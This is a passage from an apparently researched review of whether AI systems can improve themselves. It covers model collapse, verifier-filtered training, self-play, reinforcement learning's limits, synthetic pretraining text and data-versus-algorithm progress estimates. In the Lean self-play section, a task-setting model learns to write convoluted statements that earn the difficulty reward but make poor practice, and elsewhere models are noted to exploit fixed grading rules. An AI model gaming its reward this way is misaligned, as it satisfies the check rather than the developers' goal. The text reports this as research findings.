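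A theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues is less comforting. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) explains the apparent conflict by noting that the theorem covers a single round of training in which some labels come from an inaccurate model. That model's errors are consistently biased, so more data of the same kind doesn't average them out.

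Barzilai and Shamir study repeated training with accumulation, for a broad class of models that fit data by maximum likelihood. They prove that every generation can stay close to the truth even as the original data shrinks to a tiny share of the total, if each batch is large enough and the model satisfies certain smoothness conditions. They think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. They also construct examples where the smoothness conditions don't hold and the first model is excellent but the second may already be far off, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

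Results for image generators are mixed too. Turgeman and Tirer trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on a mixture of real and generated pictures. It improved on its first version whenever the training data included some new real pictures, but the improvement eventually stopped when the synthetic share was high. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one of the approximations in this kind of model is enough to cause progressive drift, even when every round includes a fixed share of fresh data. Keeping human data is therefore a good safeguard, but the proofs don't guarantee it will work for every large model.

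### Zenil's argument against self-improvement

Most of this research concerns accidental pollution of the web. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, January 2026) applies the same mathematics to recursive self-improvement. Zenil argues that a model that depends less and less on outside data must degenerate, so fully autonomous self-training can't lead to an intelligence explosion.

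The argument uses a number α, the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The rest consists of samples from the current model. The next model learns to imitate the mixture:

training distribution = α × true distribution + (1 − α) × current model's distribution

If α is zero, variety falls on average with each generation, as in the worked example. If α shrinks towards zero, the correction towards the true distribution weakens and the model's average drifts away. If α stays above a fixed positive level, the models converge to the true distribution, at least in the ideal case where a model can represent any distribution.

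The collapse results rest on these assumptions:

- The outside share falls towards zero.
- Each new model only imitates its training data. Formally, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, as next-token prediction does.
- The AI-generated part is an unselected sample from the current model.
- Each generation learns from a finite sample and adds fresh error that doesn't shrink over time.

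For the case where α is zero, Zenil also assumes that the model is flexible enough to overfit its sample.

Even if a developer filters and tests its models' outputs and keeps all its human data, the human share of its training data may well fall towards zero as AI-generated data piles up. But Zenil's definition of outside signal also includes feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and outputs that an external verifier has approved. A coding model that learns only from programs that pass independent tests could therefore have a large outside share without any new human text. So α would go to zero only if the system lost both human input and every other source of correction.

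Imitation describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning fairly well, but not RL, which favours the attempts that score well. The third assumption fails if the developer filters the outputs at all, because those that remain are no longer a random sample of what the model produces.

Keeping the old data undermines the fourth assumption, because each new batch is then a smaller part of the total and its errors count for less. Zenil treats accumulation as a way to keep the share of real data above a fixed level. But in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, that share is 1/*n* after *n* generations, which goes to zero, and in their regression proof the error stays bounded anyway. So a vanishing share of real data isn't enough by itself to cause collapse.

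Zenil's objection to verifiers is harder to dismiss. The paper accepts that a game engine or compiler can support self-improvement, but argues that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work. A learned grader could collapse along with the model, and a model can learn to exploit a simple fixed rule. The warning is plausible, but Zenil doesn't prove that an imperfect verifier must fail. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites work showing that sufficiently effective verification can reduce collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that biased selection can speed collapse up. Even an accurate test may do little to preserve variety, since a thousand programs can pass it using the same method.

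### Why checking changes the result

Zenil's most general point comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. A model's raw output is processed training data, so it can't give a successor any information about the world that was absent from that data. More samples, a larger network or a bigger archive of old outputs won't add any.

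A verifier gets around this limit because its results add information beyond the model's own output. Training a successor on all of a model's attempts at a problem gives it no new evidence about which were right, but testing each attempt does. A physical experiment can likewise supply facts that no existing text contains.

The inequality also doesn't rule out a closed loop making a model better at using what it already knows, because skill is different from information. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but finding good moves takes a lot of computation. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that even data from a biased model might be useful for other tasks, much as cleaning up an image can help a classifier without adding information.

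Preventing collapse wouldn't take models past human quality either. If the true distribution in Zenil's equation is human writing, the best possible result is a perfect imitation of human writing. To exceed that quality, a training loop has to reward something other than resemblance to human data, such as a correct proof or a faster program, and the collapse theorems don't cover such loops.

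## Training on checked AI output: experiments on self-play, verified answers and rewritten text

Checking a model's output helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a model attempts 100 maths problems and gets 20 right. If a verifier passes all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it keeps 24 answers, of which 20 (83%) are right. The model wrote all 24, but a successor trained to imitate them could do much better than the original.

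The improvement depends on how often the verifier passes right answers divided by how often it passes wrong ones. Here that ratio is 20, which raises the odds that an answer is right from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1. The table shows the share of kept answers that are right when the problems get harder or the verifier gets worse, assuming it still passes every right answer.

| Attempts that are right | Verifier passes 5% of wrong answers | Passes 20% | Passes 50% |
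|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| 5% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

Making more attempts increases the number of answers that pass the verifier, but not the share of them that are correct. Hard problems therefore need a very strict verifier, because most attempts at them are wrong. Proof checkers come closest to being strict enough. If a checker passed only one in every 100,000 wrong proofs, 99.9% of the proofs it passed would be correct, even if the model succeeded on only 1% of its attempts.

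A second round of filtering helps only if the verifier makes different mistakes than it did in the first. If its errors are random, the second round raises the model's accuracy from 83% to 99%. But if it accepts the same wrong answers every time, the only wrong answers the model still gives are the ones it learned from the first round. The verifier accepts those too, so it filters out nothing and accuracy stays at 83%.

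### When a model checks its own work

Developers would need no outside verifier if models could judge their own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on open base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model grade them, and compared the accuracy of the passing answers with that of the whole set. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. This gap is 63 points in the example above. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three grading methods gave gaps of only 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to about 3.7 points.

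The gap was close to zero on trivia questions, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models checked well enough to benefit noticeably from filtering. It raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

Song and colleagues then trained models on their own filtered answers to school maths problems and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models than in smaller ones. The models' answers also became less varied, and the models solved fewer problems when they had many attempts at each. This may be because they failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

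Another way to check without outside help is a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was right more often than a single answer on three test sets. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the vote will nearly always be right. But if the same wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the vote will usually pick it, and training will reinforce the mistake.

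### Self-play and iterated distillation

Board games avoid these problems because the rules settle every result. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play from Go to chess and shogi. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program examined many continuations to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen, so the next search started from a stronger network. Because the program played itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

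This is an example of iterated distillation. The system uses a lot of computation to find a good answer, learns to give that answer quickly, and repeats the process from a higher starting point. For a language model, the slow step can be a long chain of reasoning, or many attempts followed by a check. Song and colleagues ran a small version of this, and the gains stopped once the checked answers were no better than the model's first attempts.

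Spending extra computation doesn't always produce better answers to train on. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling, which uses extra computation to favour answers the model already considers likely. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points on moderately hard maths problems. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, a difficult American school competition, so there would have been little improvement to distil.

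Distilling a stronger model into a weaker one is more dependable. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, DeepSeek passed on the reasoning ability of its R1 model to much smaller models just by fine-tuning them on R1's written reasoning. The essay adds that AI developers train large models they never release and use them to generate data for cheaper ones. But the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to improve in some other way, and reinforcement learning is the main candidate.

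### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks to decide which answers to reward, clearly raises models' scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures reasoning capacity with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 on that problem from 1% to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%.

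In one run on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, RL raised the share of new problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. With many attempts at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23, while a version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model's successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Researchers read its solutions to six of the hardest problems it got right and found at least one sound solution for five of them. A distilled model, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model regardless of how many attempts each had.

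More recent evidence also suggests that much of what RL adds is already within the base model's reach. Zhang, Lu and colleagues took a base model with 4 billion parameters and let its RL-trained counterpart choose the next token only where the two models' preferred tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Making the base model begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the RL model. Still, the 4% came from a model that had learned where to intervene, and fixed rules that inserted words such as "Wait" did not work as well.

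The training method helps explain the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the average score, so the update has nothing to reinforce. In groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries provides a signal in only about one group in 1,250, so the model learns very little from the problems that could teach it most.

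Cai and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the model on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems, ten that it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and then returning to RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RL left it 0.5 points lower. This suggests that RL can extend what a model can do after a teacher has given it some example solutions, but it doesn't show who or what could teach a frontier model.

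Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RL did not raise pass@128 on problems in that range. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining. RL on much harder problems didn't have this effect. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested maths and coding tasks that pretraining had already covered well.

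RL can also produce new results by making familiar steps more reliable. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, the model will solve the whole problem less than once in 1,000 attempts, and has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument and reports experiments that support it.

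Experiments on combining skills give mixed results:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and 78% compared with 58% for one with 30 billion.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. RL helped it solve larger puzzles and ones that needed unfamiliar arrangements of steps.
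- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended two-part problems to longer chains, but only if the model had seen two-part examples beforehand. Knowing each part separately wasn't enough.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found that training skills separately rarely helped with problems that needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

The evidence suggests that RL can extend and combine skills a model already has in some form, but there is much weaker evidence that it can find a kind of solution the model never produces at all.

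### Models that set their own tasks

If RL works best on problems a model can barely solve, the model needs harder problems as it improves. Either people or the model itself could write them.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve programming tasks. In some tasks, the model sees a program and has to work out its output from the input, or its input from the output. In others, it has to reconstruct the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks both that the task is valid and that the answer is right. The reward for setting a task is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise one minus the success rate, so a task solved in one attempt out of eight gives a reward of 0.875.

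This method used no human-written training tasks and raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and maths tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of the same size trained by RL on human-selected problems, though models trained on human-selected maths problems still did better at maths. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people created the programming language used to check its answers.

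Training the model to set better tasks had only a small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained a related model to solve tasks but not to set them, its average score was 1.4 points lower than with both kinds of training. Over longer training runs, though, task-setting can become the weak point.

Many self-play systems stop improving early. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one to set maths problems and one to solve them, and rewards the first for problems on which the second's answers disagree. It stops improving after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026). *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a different method, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good answers, for six rounds and found little gain after the third. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*,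 argue that such loops often produce more data without giving the model more to learn in the next round. Their remedies include a larger model, more computation per answer and new material from outside.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause and kept a loop going for about 200 rounds. Their model tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy wrote an easier, related one for practice. When the reward depended only on difficulty, this copy learned to write long, convoluted statements. By late in the run, over 80% of them joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. These statements were hard enough to earn a reward but less useful as practice for the original theorems.

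To remedy this, a third copy of the model scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. With this scoring, the estimated share of theorems that the system would eventually prove was 7% higher than with RL alone. The scoring contributed only a small part of this gain, since the estimate fell from 67.1% to 65.5% without it. Writing practice problems for particular unproved theorems mattered more, since problems written without a target gave no improvement over RL alone.

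The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, also proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts per theorem. The comparison favours the small model, because it had made about 6.3 million attempts by then (roughly 1,900 per target theorem, counting practice) and its score included every theorem it had proved during training. A better sign of progress is that the system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never proved. It had no stronger teacher, but it still relied on a proof checker and on targets drawn from human maths problems.

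Other methods differ in how much outside material they use. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one method that starts from labelled examples and another that writes questions and answers from documents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one model plants bugs in software and then learns to fix them. Such systems replace some of the human work of creating exercises, but they still need documents or software to base them on.

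### Rewritten pretraining text

Most pretraining text has no right answer to check. A source document can partly substitute for one by supplying the facts, so a model only has to change how they are presented. Since rewriting adds no new facts, the practical question is whether a model learns more from training on the rewritten version than from training on the original again.

According to earlier research that *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) cites, training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but the benefit of further passes drops quickly by about the 40th. To compare synthetic text fairly with repetition, the paper fixes the computing budget at 200 billion tokens and the original text at 10 billion, so the model without synthetic text makes 20 passes over the originals.

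In several experiments, training on rewritten text improved results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the rewritten share of the training text from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat the baseline score of 13.8, and the best, with 60% to 80% rewritten text, reached 16.8. Turning documents into teaching material worked better than simply paraphrasing them. For most types of rewriting, using a model with more than a billion parameters to rewrite the text added little benefit, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the new format rather than a stronger model's knowledge. The original web text remained essential for common sense and variety of language.

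Rewriting also takes computation. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the synthetic text accounted for 27% of the total cost for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. For the larger model, that money would have paid for about 24% more ordinary training. The paper argues that rewriting is still worth the cost when original text is scarce, because repeating the same text more times adds little. Rewriting kept its advantage over repetition after fine-tuning.

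*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of synthetic data. It trained models on mostly artificial material, such as strings of nested brackets, before natural text. This helped when the computation it used was added to the usual training. When total computation was equal, using more natural text worked better, even if that meant repeating documents. A few methods showed some improvement on other measures at the smallest computation budget. The result is weak evidence about rewritten documents, which contain real language and facts, but it shows that an apparent benefit can disappear once the comparison accounts for the extra computation.

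Results also vary a lot with the method. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that simple approaches to synthetic text can give little benefit or even do harm, and that a better rewriting model doesn't reliably produce better training text. Rewriting looks like a useful way to get more from a limited stock of human text, but none of these results shows that it can replace that stock.

### Tasks without a verifier

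Most self-play with language models is limited to maths and code, where automatic checks are available. Self-improvement can be broad only if the skills models learn there carry over to other work, or if models become good judges of that work.

Some evidence suggests that skills carry over from one subject to another. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on programming tasks alone raised average maths scores by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 for another. Models that practised on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average. But maths and code are closely related, and a computer can check answers in both, so this doesn't show that the gains would extend to tasks such as choosing a good research question.

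Controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that a model needs some familiarity with a new area before RL can carry a skill over to it. The experiments used problems with the same underlying arithmetic but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the skill failed to transfer. At 1%, it transferred well, even to much longer problems. If real subjects behave similarly, a small amount of human data could help a lot, but having none would be a serious obstacle.

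The other option is to have a model grade open-ended work. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the judge's competence limits how much the model being trained can learn from the judge's rewards. Training the judge as well might raise the limit, but that requires evidence that its judgements are improving. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves despite checking their answers imperfectly, so perfect verification may not be necessary.

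A further difficulty in experimental science is that published papers record the end of the research process and leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to it, as *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* observes. Checking a scientific claim can also require a physical experiment. An AI could write a thousand plausible hypotheses in minutes, but it could train on the results only as fast as a laboratory could produce them.

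### From small models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 100 million to 72 billion parameters, while the larger DeepSeek model of 2026 has 1.6 trillion. Some findings should hold at any size because they follow from the method. For example, the standard RL update has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails, and a verifier that passes right and wrong answers equally often adds no information.

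The point at which gains stop is much less likely to carry over. In *Absolute Zero*, training on self-set tasks raised the average score by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion model and 13.2 for a 14-billion model. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off while the other two were still improving. Song and colleagues found that with some grading methods, models with more pretraining compute removed a larger share of their remaining errors by checking their own answers. A stronger model also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives RL more successes to reinforce.

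The length and design of the training run matter too. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 decline over 450 steps, but they left open whether much larger runs could let a model surpass its base model. Giving the model 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of 8, slightly improved its pass@k at large k. A plateau after three rounds of one self-play method is also weak evidence about a better design, as the 200 rounds in Lean show.

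Small experiments can also make the approach look better than it is. Many use Qwen models, which seem to respond unusually well to it. *Absolute Zero* added only 3.2 points to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, less than the 4.5 points from training on human-selected problems. Frontier models have probably seen much more of the relevant maths and code in earlier training, which would leave RL less room to add abilities on standard tasks.

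The experiments in this section mostly improve one model at one stage of training. They show that checked AI output can replace some human data, but they don't estimate the returns parameter r. The most informative experiment for recursive self-improvement would train several complete generations of models, each on the checked output of the one before, and measure whether the gain per unit of computation grows or shrinks.

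## Experiments that separate data gains from algorithm gains

Forecasters base their estimates of how fast AI could improve itself partly on how fast software improved in the past. Self-improvement will need a continuing supply of better data if past gains came mostly from better data, and more chips if they came mostly from algorithms that work better in larger training runs. Only gains that came from neither source could continue through research alone.

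### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment that separates data from algorithms in pretraining. They took a public model recipe and a public text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. A recipe covers everything except the text, such as the network's architecture and the rule for adjusting its parameters. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that got enough upvotes on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, selects pages from the whole web using a classifier trained to predict which ones will improve a model.

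The training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so Patel and Han looked for the best balance at each amount. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because prediction errors aren't comparable when the corpora differ.

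They then converted the scores into compute multipliers. A multiplier of 12 means a model needs a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave one of 3.7. Per year, that is 1.51x for data (one-standard-deviation range 1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24x for recipes (1.19 to 1.29). Improving both together gave 1.57x a year (1.49 to 1.65).

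Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about a third of the top budget. A model with one fixed effect for the recipe plus another for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a newer recipe raised scores by roughly the same amount whichever corpus it used. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, since each combination had only one run.

The separate compute multipliers, however, don't multiply to the joint gain. A joint gain of 1.57x a year comes to about 15x over six years, while 12.0 times 3.7 is 44. The two results are compatible because equal gains in score can save different amounts of compute. For example, very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, so an improvement that adds three points at one compute budget might add only one at a much smaller budget.

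*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found a similar shortfall when combining only algorithmic changes. The separate gains from several changes multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all of them gained only 7.9x. Estimates that multiply individual improvements are therefore likely to be too high.

### What would happen if the data gains stopped

Suppose better data stopped contributing but recipes kept improving at 1.24x a year. The table compares the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings of efficiency.

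| What keeps improving | Gain per year | Time to double efficiency | Share of the joint pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and recipes | 1.57x | 18 months | 100% |
| Data only | 1.51x | 20 months | 91% |
| Recipes only | 1.24x | 39 months | 48% |

If the data stopped improving, progress would fall to about half its previous pace, and a returns parameter estimated from that pace would fall in proportion. If the recipes stopped improving instead, progress would slow by only 9%. Because the two gains overlap, data's share of the total could be anything from 52% to 91%, depending on how much of the overlap is attributed to data.

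The calculation assumes that nothing replaces the data gains. The study can't show whether that is realistic, because it tested only better curation of existing human text, not synthetic data, newly written expert material or RL environments. The 12x therefore measures how much developers gained by choosing human text more carefully. The experiments with rewritten text in the previous section give only partial evidence on whether AI-made text could extend that gain.

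### Other estimates of software progress

Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57x a year is far below the best-known one of about 3x, which corresponds to the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier. The 3x estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to over 200 published evaluations of language models to separate the effect of more compute from everything else that had improved. After an update to the data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

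The interval is wide partly because published models differ in many ways at once. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating, but still thinks progress is fast. He estimates 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

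Ho also checks whether new algorithms alone could explain efficiency gains of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them, and their algorithms don't look different enough to account for it. Ho suggests that better data and larger training runs explain much of the difference, though he isn't sure their combined effect is large enough. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

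Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of this progress came from better data, and proposed a test much like the one Patel and Han later ran. Researchers would train a 2022 model design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and separately on 2025 data, using the same amount of compute each time. Millidge expected the datasets to account for most of the gain, and in Patel and Han's small models they did.

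Millidge's explanation for the gains from data is that newer datasets target the skills that benchmarks measure. Training on synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions prepares a model for those tests, while an older model trained on raw web pages might know more about subjects the tests don't cover. On this view, some of the measured gain from data comes from a closer match between training and testing, so a developer would have to keep producing new data for each new skill. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through RL and new training methods.

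Steven Byrnes reaches a similar split by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, it cost $73, about 600 times less, to train nanochat, a small open model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that 6x of this might come from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from using the chips more efficiently and 8x from better data. These are rough guesses, chosen to fit the total. Byrnes also estimates that learning algorithms have improved by about 30% a year since the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. That is close to Patel and Han's 24% for recipes.

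### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation for the fast historical estimates. They distinguish algorithms that save the same proportion of compute at every scale from scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage changes with the size of the training run.

Their main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers. They trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Prediction error falls faster for Transformers as compute grows, and the fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage increases about 2.4-fold each time its compute rises tenfold.

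A second example is how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published early scaling rules that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier rules wastes little compute in small runs but more as runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to about 10²² operations, the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023 according to their trend, though the largest runs used more. They estimate that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, correcting the scaling rule cut it by a factor of 3.7, and all the other algorithms together cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360x. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for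 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20x.

This result seems to contradict Patel and Han's because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiment could not detect gains from data. Patel and Han's comparison excluded the two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, because its oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer and every recipe used a good balance between model size and amount of text. The remaining algorithms gave 2.6x in one study and 3.7x in the other, which agree reasonably well given the different periods and tests.

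The 3,360x figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two slopes by up to 25%, while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Scale dependence can't explain why models improved in the year before Ho's article despite little growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

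### Why scale dependence matters on fixed hardware

Suppose a new architecture is ten times as efficient as the old one when researchers discover it. Over the next few years developers use ten times as much compute, and the advantage grows to 24x. Someone who compares new models with the old architecture will measure another 2.4x of software progress, even though nobody has discovered anything new. This extra gain will stop if the supply of chips stops growing.

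A software intelligence explosion takes place on roughly fixed hardware, so it could not rely on algorithmic gains that depend on growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the slowdown using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute growing as it did historically, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Even that slower rate depended mostly on the one-time switch to Transformers.

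Estimates of the returns parameter from past progress may therefore be too high for fixed hardware. Small experiments can also easily miss ideas whose benefits depend on scale, as multi-query attention showed.

Forethought also gives a counterargument. Each new level of compute may make new useful algorithms available, in which case progress at 10¹⁸ operations is weak evidence of what a large AI workforce could find at 10²⁷ or 10³². A developer that already trains at that scale would get the full benefit of a new scale-dependent algorithm immediately, even if its hardware stayed fixed and its older discoveries stopped becoming more valuable. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on whether major discoveries like the Transformer are as rare for AI researchers as they have been for people.

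### Would the split hold for large models?

By one estimate, the largest pretraining runs used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. The gains from data and from algorithms could both be different at that scale.

Some improvements to training recipes don't show up in small runs. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports on 64 pretraining runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to test Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. The benefit of these layers was generally too small to see in earlier runs, even though those used about 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. With at least a trillion tokens of training text, Canon layers raised Transformers' average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points in every setting. The largest model also needed about 30% less training text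 with Canon layers to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Differences between corpora remained large at this scale too. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Models trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 and 7 points higher than those trained on two other heavily filtered corpora. The comparison between data and architecture is uneven, because it sets one change in architecture against a whole new corpus. Nemotron-CC also combines filtering with text rewritten by language models, so some of its advantage may come from AI-generated data.

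Patel and Han suggest that clean data may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, while a large one may learn from useful text without much harm from the rest. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found evidence for this. They compared a 670-million-token sample of an unfiltered web crawl with five filtered versions. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with larger models and long enough training. Large models even benefited from additional documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared in the same document.

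Filtering is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate for the largest current runs. But the best filter becomes less strict well before that point. A relationship fitted in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) predicts that training works best on about the top 3% of one large collection at 10¹⁹ operations and the top 10% at 10²³. For another collection, it predicts 30% at 10²³.

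Another effect of scale would favour newer corpora, because they contain more text. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough. The experiment therefore tested the quality of the corpora much more than their size. Training a model on a trillion tokens would require repeating OpenWebText more than 100 times, which would give the larger modern corpora an additional advantage. Larger experiments might therefore show a smaller gain from filtering but a bigger one from having more text.

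The benchmarks are another weakness. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus with scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. OLMES consists mainly of questions in ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's material may have helped little, and a coding test might have ranked the two differently. Easy tests can also hide differences between model designs. Allen-Zhu found that some alternatives to the Transformer matched or beat it on standard benchmarks but couldn't reliably retrieve a stated fact from a passage of 500 tokens.

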